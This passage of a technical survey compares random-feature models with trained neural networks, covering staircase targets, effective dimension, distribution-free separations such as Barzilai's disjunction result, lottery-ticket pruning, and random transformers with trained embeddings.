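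The theorem still applies if the initial output is nonzero but smaller than the required advantage. If the initial output is larger, gradient descent can succeed even when the tangent features at that start have no advantage. In that case, for the squared error, the tangent features at some other random start have a small advantage, but finding that start requires knowing the input distribution.

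Dense parities, which involve about half of the coordinates, give neither kind of model a usable signal when the inputs are uniform. At any fixed weights, the target affects each entry of a network's gradient only through the inner product of the label with a fixed function of the input. The squares of this function's inner products with all 2ᵈ parities of d coordinates add up to at most its mean square, by the same inequality that limits random features. For d = 30 and a mean square of 1, a typical parity therefore changes the entry by at most about 3 × 10⁻⁵. Detecting this change takes on the order of a billion examples. With fewer, training follows nearly the same path whichever parity supplies the labels.

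The difficulty is computational, since Gaussian elimination can identify a noiseless 30-bit parity from a few dozen random examples. *The merged-staircase property* cites constructions in which gradient descent on a specially designed network emulates essentially any efficient learning algorithm, so the barrier applies to gradient training of the regular architectures people use, not to all networks.

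### Staircases

A high-degree term is much easier to learn when the target also contains suitable terms of lower degree. Compare x₁x₂x₃ with

y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

for uniform ±1 inputs. Suppose the hidden weights start near zero and the activation is smooth, so that σ′ is initially almost constant. The average of yx₁ is 1, and the average of y times any other coordinate is zero. The first steps therefore change only w₁.

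Once w₁ is no longer zero, σ′(⟨w, x⟩) depends on x₁. The gradient for w₂ contains the average of x₁x₂ · x₂ · σ′ = x₁σ′, which was zero before but is now nonzero. After w₂ has grown, σ′ depends on both coordinates, and the average of x₁x₂σ′ makes w₃ grow in the same way. Learning each term therefore gives the next weight a nonzero gradient. If the target is x₁x₂x₃ alone, all of these averages are zero at the start, so the process does not begin.

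*The merged-staircase property* proves that, under a particular form of one-pass training, on the order of d examples are enough to learn the staircase but not x₁x₂x₃. Linear methods need on the order of d³ examples to learn either. When d = 100, a model using 10,000 random features whose weights have independent random signs has an expected relative error of at least 31% on the staircase, because it misses nearly all of the third term.

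A target has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be ordered so that each introduces at most one new coordinate. The sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has this property because its first four terms introduce the coordinates one at a time, but x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ lacks it because x₃x₄ introduces two at once. The property is necessary for learning with about d examples in this setting, and it is sufficient for almost all choices of coefficients, with certain symmetric targets as the exceptions. When the number of steps in the staircase grows slowly with d, gradient descent needs only polynomially many examples, while every linear method needs more than polynomially many.

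Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extend the idea to larger jumps. A target's leap is the largest number of new coordinates that any one term adds, when the terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. They conjecture that the time needed is about d^max(leap, 2), up to logarithmic factors. Each step takes about d operations, so training needs about d steps for a leap of 1 or 2 and d^(leap−1) for a larger one, much like the information exponent. They prove a version for certain targets with Gaussian inputs, in which training moves from one plateau to the next as the network learns new coordinates. Their conjecture predates the results on repeated data.

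### Composed targets and deeper networks

In a deeper network, one layer can learn a simple part of the target and the next can build on it. In *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2019) study targets of the form F(x) + αG(F(x)), where α is small and G is a more complicated function of the simple signal F. Their network has two hidden layers and a skip connection, which adds the first layer's output to the second's.

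Stochastic gradient descent trains both hidden layers at once and reaches a loss of order α⁴ for every input distribution. The number of examples this takes depends on the complexity of F but not on that of the composition G(F(x)). In some simple cases, no kernel method given the same number of examples gets below a loss of about α². At α = 0.1, the two losses are 0.0001 and 0.01, ignoring constants. If F consists of two linear functions and G is a polynomial of degree 10, about d examples are enough to reach the smaller loss, whereas earlier guarantees required about d¹⁰ to learn any useful part of G(F(x)).

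Training the first layer alone and then freezing it would not give this result. The first layer cannot represent G(F(x)), so it can end up with an error of order α in F, which the second layer may be unable to correct.

More recent results cover greater depth, under stronger conditions. *From Information to Generative Exponent* extends its analysis to sparsely connected networks with D layers. Under further assumptions, these networks need almost d examples when the D-th power of g has an information exponent of 1 or 2. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* goes deeper still by assuming that each example comes with many labels, such as "wheel", "window" and "car". The simplest labels are low-degree threshold functions of the input, and each of the others is a low-degree threshold function of simpler labels.

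The paper trains a residual network one block at a time. Each block passes the current predictions through a layer of frozen random weights, and only the linear readout on top is trained. The first block learns the simplest labels. Several more blocks make those predictions more certain, and the next level of labels then becomes learnable. The labels do not need to be sorted by level beforehand. A dense parity fits this scheme if the training data also include labels for the individual coordinates and the partial products x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃ and so on, because each product depends on only two simpler labels. The random weights are useful here at every level because the learned predictions fed into them reduce each task to one of low degree.

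### How close the guarantees are to ordinary training

Ordinary training starts from a standard random initialization and updates all the weights together over many passes through the data. Most of the proofs modify this procedure to keep the analysis tractable.

| Result | Main changes to training |
|---|---|
| Ben Arous and colleagues | One unit with weights of fixed length, trained in a single pass |
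| Bietti and colleagues | One direction shared by all units; biases frozen at random values |
| Lee and colleagues | Hidden layer first, readout second; each batch used exactly twice; special polynomial activations for polynomial targets |
| *The merged-staircase property* | Single pass; layers trained separately in the general proof; specially chosen activations |
| Daniely and Malach | One large first step, then very small ones; exact gradients instead of sampled ones |
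| *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* | One block at a time; first layer of each block frozen at random values |

Some of these changes are larger than they look. In Daniely and Malach's first step, the penalty on large weights exactly cancels the initial hidden weights, so only the gradient remains. Lee and colleagues average each updated weight vector with the previous one, because rescaling the weights could otherwise obscure the useful signal.

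The experiments suggest that the mechanism does not depend on such changes. The ReLU network on the cubic target, the architectures that Barak and colleagues tested and the 128-unit network on biased parities all learned features with fairly standard training. But stochastic gradient descent fell short when Allen-Zhu and Li used 5,000 examples to train two-layer networks on degree-6 polynomials that depend on six of 40 coordinates. Even after an extensive search over network sizes, learning rates and penalties, it did not find solutions with weights as small as those of a network they built by hand. A method that could find such small-weight solutions would be able to learn from about d examples.

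Not every proved advantage of a trained network comes from learned features. In *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks*, Safran and Lee (2021) use a target that is 1 inside a ball and 0 outside. They freeze the network's hidden weights at random values, train the readout, and clip the output to between 0 and 1. For suitable input distributions, gradient descent learns the target to any accuracy with polynomial resources. Without the clipping, no two-layer network of less than exponential width can reduce the square error below order 1/d⁴ on some of these distributions, even with trained hidden weights. Random features with a single nonlinearity after the readout can thus outperform learned features without one. The lower bounds for random-feature models do not cover this network because they assume that the readout is the final step.

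## How the gap depends on the data and on the measure of error

Most of the lower bounds so far assume inputs that spread evenly in all d directions, and they use squared error. The gap between random and learned features can shrink when the inputs spread unevenly, as photographs do, or when only the sign of the output matters, as in classification.

### Inputs that vary mostly in a few directions

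*When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (2020), by Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, studies inputs with a few strong directions. After a suitable rotation, d₀ of the d coordinates have variance r², with r at least 1, and the rest have variance 1. The target depends only on the strong coordinates. The staircase described earlier for the sphere then reappears, with d replaced by an effective dimension:

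d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²).

A short calculation explains the formula. The total variance of the inputs is V = r²d₀ + (d − d₀). A random-feature kernel depends on the inner product of two inputs divided by V, and each strong coordinate contributes a fraction r²/V. A product of k strong coordinates therefore has a weight of order (r²/V)ᵏ in the kernel, and fitting it takes roughly (V/r²)ᵏ features, the inverse of that weight. The ratio V/r² equals d₀ + (d − d₀)/r², which is within a factor of two of d_eff. The effective dimension is therefore roughly the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction, and anyone can compute this ratio for the inputs to any layer of a trained network, including a language model.

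If d = 1,000, d₀ = 20 and all directions have the same variance, the ratio is 1,000 and a cubic target needs on the order of a billion random features, ignoring constants. With r² = 10, the ratio falls to 118 and the number of features to 1.6 million. With r² = 100, the ratio is about 30 and the number of features about 26,000. A learned-feature network can align its weights with the 20 relevant directions whatever r is, so the width it needs depends only on d₀. The gap is therefore widest when all directions have the same variance, and it narrows as the variance of the relevant directions grows relative to the others.

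Strong directions help random features only if the target uses them. If the target depended on three of the weak coordinates, the same calculation would give a weight of 1/V³. For r² = 100, V is 2,980, so the cubic would need about 26 times as many random features as with even inputs.

Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that image classification is a favorable case for kernel methods, because most of the variation in natural images is in smooth, low-frequency patterns that also carry much of the information about the label. They tested this on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grayscale pictures of clothing, by adding noise to the high-frequency components. The noise spreads the variation more evenly across frequencies without changing the labels. As they added more noise, kernel methods lost much more accuracy than trained networks. This would help explain why random features came close to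 trained networks on CIFAR-10.

### Why the sign is harder to bound than the value

Suppose the label h(x) is always +1 or −1 and a readout g has the same sign as h at every input. As a classifier, g is perfect. In square error, the share of h that g captures after the best rescaling is

(average of |g|)² / (average of g²).

The captured share can be tiny if the size of g varies a lot. If |g| equals 4 on half of the inputs, 16 on a quarter, 64 on an eighth and so on, up to 4²⁰, the captured share is about three millionths, even though g classifies every input correctly. The counting argument only limits the captured share, so it cannot rule out such a readout.

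The bound does rule out readouts whose outputs vary less in size. If the size of the readout's output, |g|, always lies between 1 and K, the captured share is at least 1/K. For the 30-bit parities, N features capture an average share of at most N/2³⁰. Classifying every parity perfectly with outputs between 1 and 1,000 in size therefore takes at least 1.07 million features. The bound weakens as K grows, and the definition of a linear classifier doesn't limit K.

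Kamath and colleagues explain why a strong bound without such a limit would be hard to prove. Their argument uses a single function E(h, x), which takes a description of the target h and an input x, both written in bits, and returns h(x). A depth-two threshold circuit is a two-layer network whose units output only the sign of a weighted sum. Alman and Williams proved that if a small circuit of this kind computes E, then a small number of suitably drawn random features can classify every target in the class with small error. So a proof that some explicit class needs many random features would also prove that no small depth-two threshold circuit computes its E. Proving such limits on circuits was already a long-standing open problem in 2020, when Kamath and colleagues wrote.

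The obstacle applies to lower bounds that cover every rule for drawing features. Alman and Williams's theorem uses specially designed features, so a lower bound for standard random ReLU units alone would not settle the circuit question.

Kamath and colleagues also use this theorem to construct a class of 2ᵈ decision lists, which are chains of rules such as "if this condition holds, answer yes; otherwise, if that one holds, answer no." On the order of d⁴/ε random features are enough to match any function in the class with an expected classification error of at most ε, under any input distribution. But one fixed set of features that gets every label right for every function in the class must have a size exponential in d^(1/4). The random features and their coefficients are extremely large, as in the example with powers of 4.

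### Random layers that separate two classes

Other results concern how many random features are enough to classify every input correctly. *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks* (Dirksen, Genzel and colleagues, 2021) covers any two classes of inputs in the unit ball, as long as points of opposite classes are at least δ apart. The inputs pass through two layers of random ReLU units with Gaussian weights and uniformly distributed biases. If both layers are wide enough, then with high probability a single readout separates the classes with a positive margin.

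The required width depends on the shape of the classes through their Gaussian mean width, which is the average, over random Gaussian vectors, of the largest inner product between the vector and any point of the set. The mean width is about √d for the unit ball in d dimensions and about √k for a k-dimensional slice of the ball. The second layer's width is exponential in the square of the mean width, so in the worst case it is exponential in d. If the classes lie in a moderate number of k-dimensional subspaces, k replaces d in the exponent. The required width then depends on the dimension of the data and not on the number of input coordinates, as in the effective-dimension theorem.

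The theorem is a poor guide to how wide a network must be in practice. The exponent contains a factor of 1/δ⁸, which is 100 million for δ = 0.1. For a finite set of points, the guaranteed width is the number of points raised to a power that grows with 1/δ. Dirksen and colleagues point out that other work achieves perfect memorization with a number of neurons roughly proportional to the number of points, and they expect their exponent can be improved.

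The theorem is consistent with the lower bounds for parities. When the corners of the cube are scaled to fit into the unit ball, the closest corners of opposite parity are only 2/√d apart. The exponent is then at least of order d⁵, so the guaranteed width is far greater than the number of inputs, 2ᵈ.

*Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes* (Liu and Yang, November 2026) extends the result to unbounded classes. Liu and Yang first show that a finite ReLU network, with trained or untrained weights, can separate two classes with a positive margin exactly when finitely many closed convex sets cover each class and every two sets from opposite classes are a positive distance apart. Two hidden layers are always enough when this condition holds, but one is sometimes too few. Their example is the parity of three signs, in which all points in three dimensions whose coordinates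 each have absolute value at least 1 are classified by the sign of x₁x₂x₃. The four-unit construction given earlier computes this parity on the corners of the cube, but no finite network with one hidden layer separates the unbounded classes.

Random layers need a further condition. For each pair of opposite convex sets, the directions from points of one set to points of the other must not include both a direction and its exact opposite, even in the limit. If the classes are finite unions of convex sets that satisfy this condition, two wide enough random layers separate them with high probability. With the other geometric quantities held fixed, the sufficient widths grow at most linearly with the dimension of the space that the differences between points span. But they grow exponentially with the number of convex sets and with the ratio of the sets' distance from the origin to the gap between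 them, so a class that needs many pieces can still require a very large network.

An example in the plane shows what goes wrong without the condition. Both classes lie in the half-plane x₁ ≥ 0. The positive class has x₂ between 1 and 2 or between −2 and −1, and the negative class has x₂ between −1/2 and 1/2. Two units with the right weights can separate the classes, because σ(x₂) + σ(−x₂) equals |x₂|, which is above 3/4 for the positive class and below 3/4 for the negative class. Liu and Yang prove that a random network of any finite width and depth fails with probability 1.

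The reason is easiest to see with one hidden layer. A random unit almost surely has a non-zero weight on x₁. Far enough to the right, the sign of that weight determines whether the unit is on, so the unit computes a linear function (or zero) across all three strips. Every readout is therefore linear there as well. If it is positive at heights 1.5 and −1.5, it is also positive at height 0, where it should be negative.

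This gap in width is infinite, but only if the network must classify every point correctly. Inputs very far to the right are rare under any fixed distribution, and random features can do well on the others. Training would also have to bring the weights on x₁ to exactly zero to meet the same requirement.

### Learning under every input distribution

Nearly all the separations so far assume a particular input distribution, usually Gaussian or uniform. A separation would be more convincing if the network learned its targets under every distribution and fixed features still failed. It was unclear whether such a case could exist.

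Karchmer and Malach (2025), in *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent*, proved a result that seemed to count against such a gap. Take a class of ±1-valued targets and any differentiable model with p trained parameters and outputs between −1 and 1. Training takes T mini-batch steps and rounds every entry of the gradient to a multiple of c. Suppose this procedure brings half the squared error down to 1/10 for every target in the class and every input distribution. Then, for any probability distribution over the targets, a number of random features polynomial in Tp/c² is enough to approximate all but an arbitrarily small constant fraction of the targets, with small classification error under every input distribution.

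The proof has three steps:

1. Gradients of limited precision contain no more information than approximate averages over the data. About Tp such averages, called statistical queries, can replace the whole training run.
2. An algorithm that uses so few queries can only learn a class whose statistical query dimension D is at most of order Tp/c².
3. If D is small, two functions drawn at random from the class have a noticeable correlation: the average of its square is at least of order 1/D⁸. A random member of the class, with its sign flipped if necessary, is therefore a slightly better predictor of the target than chance. Boosting, the technique behind AdaBoost, combines many of these weak predictors into an accurate one.

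The random features here are functions drawn from the target class, not random ReLU units, and drawing them requires full knowledge of the class. The number of features is also very large, with Karchmer and Malach bounding it by roughly D²⁴. Ignoring constants, this bound is 10²⁴ even for D = 10.

The limit on precision is essential to the theorem, which requires the batch size b times c² to be at least of order log(Tp). If c is below 1/(8b), gradient descent on a specially designed model can emulate any efficient learning algorithm, as in the constructions mentioned earlier. It could then learn parities under every distribution, and parities do not have small random-feature approximations. Karchmer and Malach conclude that gradient descent often gets its advantage from assumptions about the input distribution.

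Feldman, Kamath and Srebro (2026) posed a stricter version of the question as an open problem at the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), in *Is the Power of Deep Learning over Linear Models Inherently Distribution Dependent?* They asked whether a class that statistical queries can learn under every input distribution must have low dimension complexity. They asked the same about classes that gradient descent can learn on an ordinary neural network. For classification, dimension complexity is the number of fixed features needed to get every sign right, even if the exact values are wrong.

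Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) state both questions quantitatively in *VALG*. The first is whether the dimension complexity of the class is at most a constant times TS if a fully connected ReLU network with S parameters learns the class in T steps of stochastic gradient descent. The second is whether it is at most a constant times q/τ² if an algorithm learns the class with q queries, each accurate to within τ.

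VALG is an AI system for learning-theory research, built on the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. Its developers ran it on nine problems from COLT 2026. It fully solved two others but reached only partial results on the two questions discussed here, which an AI grader scored at 5.25 and 3.00 out of 10 for progress. Zhang and colleagues' theorems all support the answer "yes" under extra assumptions. The best-rated theorem covers two-layer networks without biases and targets that change sign when the input does. It requires an error below about 1/(2d). Since σ(z) − σ(−z) = z, the difference between such a network's outputs at x and −x is linear in x. The proof uses this to show that a linear function of the raw inputs already classifies every target in the class correctly.

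Another theorem assumes that each hidden unit keeps the same on–off pattern throughout training, which is close to assuming lazy training. For statistical queries, VALG assumed that the learner's average outputs span a low-dimensional space, which is most of what it needed to prove. Without such assumptions, the answer to the statistical-query question is "no".

### Disjunctions of conjunctions

*A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity* (Patel, September 2026) gave the counterexample. Each input has d = m³ yes/no variables, divided into m known blocks of m² variables. (Here m is the number of blocks, not of training examples.) Each target has one conjunction (a list of requirements that must all hold) per block, and its value is "yes" if at least one block satisfies its conjunction. With m = 2, a target could be "x₁ and not x₃, or x₆ and x₇".

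An earlier theorem by Razborov and Sherstov implies that the dimension complexity of this class is at least 2^(cm) for some constant c > 0. Patel shows that statistical queries can learn it much more efficiently. If one label is noticeably more common than the other, always predicting the more common label is better than chance. Otherwise, about half of the inputs are labeled "yes" and each satisfies at least one of the m conjunctions, so some conjunction holds on at least 1/(3m) of all inputs. That conjunction never holds on an input labeled "no", so predicting "yes" exactly when it holds is right with probability at least 1/2 + 1/(5m).

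A recent algorithm by Diakonikolas and colleagues can find a conjunction that predicts nearly as well as the best one, even though no single conjunction fits the labels. On a block of m² variables, it needs exp(m^(2/3)) queries, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Running it on every block gives a predictor slightly better than chance, and boosting makes that predictor accurate. The number of queries and the inverse of their tolerance both stay at about exp(m^(2/3)), so for large m they are far below 2^(cm).

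Patel's algorithm is not a neural network. In October 2026, *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, by Daniel Barzilai, proved that a two-layer ReLU network can learn the same class. For every target and every input distribution, its expected classification error is at most ε, and its training cost is at most

exp(O(m^(2/3) log²(m/ε))).

If R is the time available for training, measured as the number of parameters times the number of examples, there is a class that the network learns within that time and whose dimension complexity is at least R raised to a power of order (log R)^(1/3). This gap is superpolynomial, because it eventually exceeds every fixed power of R, but it is not exponential in R.

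### How one noisy step produces the features

The hidden layer has m groups of units, one for each block. Each unit receives 2m² literals, which are the m² variables of its block and their negations. Exactly m² of these literals equal 1 on any input. The hidden weights start as small Gaussian numbers, and the biases are spread over a wide range.

Training changes the hidden layer only once. While computing the gradient, the algorithm adds independent Gaussian noise to the bias for each example in a batch and each hidden unit. It then moves every hidden weight and bias by exactly 1 in the direction that lowers the loss, or leaves it unchanged if its gradient is zero. Stochastic gradient descent then fits the readout, which is a convex problem.

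The noise occasionally turns a unit on for a small set of examples labeled "yes" and off for all the others in the batch. Barzilai calls such a unit useful if its starting values are also suitable. The weight of a literal then has a non-zero gradient exactly when the literal equals 1 in at least one example of the set, so the step adds 1 to those weights and leaves the others unchanged. On a new input x, the unit computes

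σ(b − count(x) + ⟨w₀, x⟩),

where b is a shifted starting bias, w₀ is the random starting weight vector, and x stands for the block's literals. The count is the number of literals that equal 1 in x but equaled 0 in every example of the set.

This count helps to recognize the conjunction. A literal that violates the conjunction equals 0 in every example that satisfies it, so if all the examples in the set satisfy the conjunction, the count includes every violation. It can also include harmless literals that happen to equal 0 in every example in the set, so a larger set gives a better count. For any limit r, a suitable set of at most 2m²/(r + 1) examples keeps the count at or below r on almost every input that satisfies the conjunction. If an input has a higher count, the answer for that block can safely be "no".

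Among the remaining inputs, the readout has to distinguish zero violations from one or more. A polynomial whose degree is about √r times a logarithm can equal 1 when there are no violations and stay near 0 when there are 1 to r. The network builds this polynomial from the random starting weights. The readout can combine, with alternating signs, useful units whose biases b lie at whole and half steps. The result is the random feature σ(⟨w₀, x⟩) when the number of violations is at most r and zero when it is higher, apart from a term that depends only on that number and that the readout can also remove. Many such features with different w₀ add up to the polynomial.

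The leftover random weights thus do part of the computation in this trained network. The learned change to the weights supplies the count that turns the random features on and off, and the leftover random weights supply the features that the readout combines into the polynomial. In a useful unit, the random part of the weight vector is at most 1/(16m²) as long as the learned change.

The limit r determines the required width. The noise has to single out about m²/r examples by chance, so useful units are rare, and getting enough of them requires a width exponential in m²/r. The polynomial requires a width exponential in √r. Setting r to about m^(4/3) makes both exponents about m^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors.

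### How natural the network is

The network's groups of units match the blocks of the task, so its designer has to know which variables belong together. Zhang and colleagues pose the problem for a fully connected network trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Barzilai considers the problem settled because two-stage training and added noise are both common in the theory of feature learning, but he leaves open whether ordinary stochastic gradient descent without added noise can achieve a similar separation. The question about networks is still open as Zhang and colleagues posed it.

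The single step on the hidden layer also depends on some gradient entries being exactly zero. A zero entry leaves its weight unchanged, while any other value, however small, moves the weight by 1. A small error in every entry would therefore move the weights that should stay unchanged and make the count wrong.

The result compares growth rates, and the networks it describes are too large to build. The proof sets the number of units per block to exp(C³m^(2/3) log²(m/ε)), with a constant C of at least 960. Even if the error were the largest allowed and the lower bound were as high as 2ᵐ, the network would be smaller than the bound only for m above about 10³⁹.

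### Exact for every function, approximate for most

Barzilai's theorem and Karchmer and Malach's theorem both concern classes that gradient descent learns under every input distribution. Barzilai's theorem shows that such a class can require superpolynomially many fixed features, while Karchmer and Malach's shows that polynomially many random features are enough. The two results are compatible because they set different requirements for the features. Barzilai's theorem is about dimension complexity, which requires the right sign for every function in the class at every input. Karchmer and Malach allow a small classification error, draw the features at random and let a small fraction of the functions fail.

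The result about exact signs also limits approximation, which matters because the network itself makes errors. By Gordan's theorem in linear algebra, if no readout over N fixed features has the same sign as h everywhere, then some input distribution makes every one of those features uncorrelated with h. Under that distribution, the readout with the least square error outputs zero everywhere. So for any set of fewer than 2^(cm) features, there is a disjunction and an input distribution for which no readout has lower square error than zero output, while the network still learns the disjunction to small error.

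However, the hard function and the hard distribution depend on the chosen features, and drawing features at random can avoid this kind of failure. For the decision lists described earlier, representing the signs exactly takes exponentially many fixed features, but polynomially many random features can approximate every function in the class. Karchmer and Malach give a more extreme class of functions on d inputs of ±1. The class has dimension complexity exponential in d^(1/4), but for any distribution over the target functions, on the order of 1/ε random features approximate most of them, regardless of d.

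Both theorems can apply to the same class. Barzilai's training does not meet the precision condition, because it depends on exact zeros and its second stage uses one example at a time. But the proof by Karchmer and Malach requires only a small statistical query dimension, and Patel's algorithm guarantees that this dimension is at most about exp(m^(2/3)) for the disjunctions. Raising this bound to the 24th power multiplies the exponent by 24 but does not change how it grows with m. For large m, random features can therefore approximate most of the disjunctions with far fewer than 2^(cm) features. The number of features they use has the same form as the computation needed to train the network, up to constants and logarithmic factors in the exponent.

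## Random weights that training selects or steers

The lower bounds on random features assume that the features are independent of the target and that training adjusts only a linear readout. Training can break these assumptions without changing any random weight. It can select which random weights to keep, or steer them by learning what goes into them. Random weights can then take part in computations that random-feature models cannot carry out at a reasonable size, as they do in the rare useful units of Barzilai's proof.

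### Where the proofs use the conditions

Yehudai and Shamir describe their features as "chosen obliviously of the target neuron", and their proof relies on this in two places. First, a fixed feature is nearly uncorrelated with a wave in a typical direction w, but a feature that depended on w could be the wave itself. Second, the rotation argument requires a matrix whose distribution stays the same under rotation, so it fails once training has adjusted the matrix towards the target's direction.

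With fixed features, a linear readout confines the model to one subspace of N dimensions. If training can also change the features, each setting gives a different subspace. The counting argument still gives a bound if training can choose, after seeing the target, among K sets of N features. For each set, the captured shares of M orthonormal targets add up to at most N. Even if every target gets its best set, the shares add up to at most KN, so the average captured share is at most KN/M.

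Choosing among K sets takes log₂ K bits of information, and each extra bit doubles this limit. For the parities with d = 30, fitting every target perfectly with 31 features requires at least 25 bits. With a single fixed set, the same fit requires more than a billion features. In general, when the number of uncorrelated targets grows exponentially with d, the number of bits needed to overcome the bound grows only linearly with d.

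### Deleting whole units

In *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020) studied what a random network can compute if training can only delete parts of it. They distinguished deleting whole hidden units from deleting individual weights.

Deleting units from a two-layer random network makes it no more expressive than a random-feature model with the same units. Deletion sets some output weights to zero and leaves the rest at their random values, which is one possible readout over the original features. The lower bounds hold even for the best readout, so deletion cannot efficiently approximate the single ReLU unit in Yehudai and Shamir's theorem to the accuracy the theorem specifies.

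The paper also proves the converse, that deleting units from a random network can match any random-feature model if the network is polynomially wider than the model. The proof divides the network into many groups, each the size of the random-feature model. For each group, it finds good readout coefficients and scales them to lie between −1 and 1. It then keeps a unit only if its random output weight is close to its scaled coefficient. Every unit has the same chance of being kept, so the sum over many groups comes close to a multiple of a good random-feature model. Multiplying the output by a constant corrects the scale.

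### Deleting individual weights

Deleting individual weights changes the features themselves. For example, with d = 100, 10,000 random units capture at most 6.2% of the parity x₁x₂x₃ on average. If we delete every hidden weight except those on x₁, x₂ and x₃, the remaining weights are as random as before, but each unit now depends on only three signs. There are eight combinations of these signs, so a readout from a few dozen units with random biases can almost certainly fit any function of the three signs exactly. Specifying which three of the 100 coordinates to keep takes 17.3 bits.

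Malach and colleagues prove that deleting weights is enough even without a trained readout. The target can be any ReLU network of depth l with suitably bounded weights. The starting network has depth 2l, with weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. If its width is a large enough polynomial in the size of the target and the inverse of the allowed error ε, then with high probability some of its weights can be deleted to leave a network that matches the target to within ε at every input in the unit ball. The remaining network has only a constant factor more weights than the target.

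The proof copies one weight at a time, using the identity

wx = σ(wx) − σ(−wx).

To copy the weight w, we look for one hidden unit whose weight on x is close to w and whose output weight is close to 1, and another whose corresponding weights are close to −w and −1. We then delete all the other weights leading into these two units. Both of a unit's random weights must be close to their desired values, so a unit qualifies with probability of order ε², and on the order of 1/ε² units are enough to find both units. Repeating this for every weight reproduces a layer of the target with two random layers, which is why the random network is twice as deep.

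This method can reproduce a single ReLU unit with a network of polynomial size. The theorem requires bounded inputs, whereas Yehudai and Shamir's lower bound is for Gaussian inputs. The difference is minor because Gaussian inputs are almost never longer than a small multiple of √d, and the required width grows only polynomially with the maximum input length.

### Smaller networks through subset sums

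The proof requires a width that is polynomial but very large. For a target network of width h and depth l, with at most h inputs, the required width is of order h⁵l²/ε², up to logarithmic factors. By the paper's formula, copying one weight to within 0.02 with 99% probability takes about 212,000 random units.

Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, reduced this to order h log(hl/ε). They approximate each weight w with a sum of several random numbers instead of a single one. Twenty-one random numbers have about two million subsets, so at least one subset's sum is likely to be very close to w. Lueker proved that a single set of on the order of log(1/ε) random numbers is enough for every w between −1/2 and 1/2.

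Pensia and colleagues tested the idea on a network with 500 hidden units that classified handwritten digits with 97.19% accuracy. They replaced each of its 397,000 weights with a sum of random numbers, using 3,725,871 numbers in all, and the accuracy stayed the same. Finding the sums took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores.

Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets*, prove a similar logarithmic bound for weights restricted to a finite grid of values, where deleting weights can reproduce a target exactly. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025) studies the same question for the attention layers used in language models.

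These theorems show that good deletions exist, but not that an efficient method can find them. Malach and colleagues point out that finding the best deletions is computationally hard in the worst case, because it would also solve the hard problem of finding the best small network. Still, heuristic searches work well on some practical tasks. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) reports a subnetwork of a random Wide ResNet-50 that, with its weight values unchanged, matches the accuracy of a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (2021), Shen, Yao and colleagues made each layer of a translation model by applying different deletions to the same random matrices. The model reached 98% and 92% of a trained model's score on two benchmarks, but it also used word vectors from earlier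 training.

### The information in a mask

A mask is the list of which weights to keep. The values of the surviving weights were drawn before the task was known, so everything that a pruned random network has learned is in the mask. The mask is useless without those weights, much as a list of page and line numbers is useless without the book. But the random weights contain no information about the task until the mask selects among them.

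Pensia and colleagues use a counting argument to show that their width is close to the best possible. A random network with P weights has at most 2ᴾ masks. To approximate every linear map from d inputs to d outputs with norm at most 1 to within error ε, it needs a separate mask for any two maps too far apart for one mask to approximate both. P must therefore be at least of order d² log(1/ε), whatever distribution the weights are drawn from.

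In *No Free Prune*, Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024) count a mask learned from data as parameters. Up to logarithmic factors, their effective parameter count is the number of surviving weights plus the mutual information between the mask and the data, which is the number of bits the mask contains about the data. A mask that keeps 5% of a million weights can hold up to about 286,000 bits, or 5.7 bits per surviving weight. Their theorem concerns networks that also train the surviving weights. If those weights stay random, only the mask can store information from the data.

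### Training only the embeddings and the output layer

Steering keeps all the random weights and changes what they act on. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) tested this on transformers, the type of network used in most language models. A transformer first turns each token, such as a word or digit, into a vector called its embedding, which also depends on the token's position. Attention layers combine vectors from different positions, and feed-forward layers transform each vector separately. A linear output layer then scores the possible next tokens.

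Zhong and Andreas froze the attention and feed-forward layers at their random starting values and trained only the embeddings and the output layer. For comparison, they trained the output layer alone, which makes the network a random-feature model. The table gives the median test accuracy over ten random starts for networks with two layers and a width of 1,024.

| Task | Output layer only | Embeddings and output layer | All weights |
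|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 0.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Looking up one of up to 30 pairs | 17.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 27.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Checking whether parentheses balance | 92.3% | 100% | 92.3% |

Poorly chosen training settings probably caused the lower score for full training on the parentheses task. The networks had about 25.2 million frozen weights and 90,112 to 626,688 trained ones, depending on the task.

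Width matters much more when the inner layers are random. At a width of 16, full training reached 97.2% on modular addition, but training only the embeddings and the output layer reached 1.3%. In a test with 262,144 random associations and a width of 128, networks with frozen inner layers stored 0.41 bits per trained weight, compared with 2.88 for full training. On simple children's stories, a frozen network with about 10 million trained weights produced largely grammatical text, but it predicted the next token only about as well as a fully trained network with 0.7 million weights.

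Zhong and Andreas attribute the successes to what they call subspace selection. Training finds embeddings that keep the computation within a few directions, in which the random layers already do roughly what the task requires. In the modular addition network, ten directions out of 1,024 accounted for 73% of the variance of the embeddings and 45% of the variance after the second layer. The ten most variable individual units accounted for only about 3% of each, so the computation was spread over many units, unlike in a pruned network.

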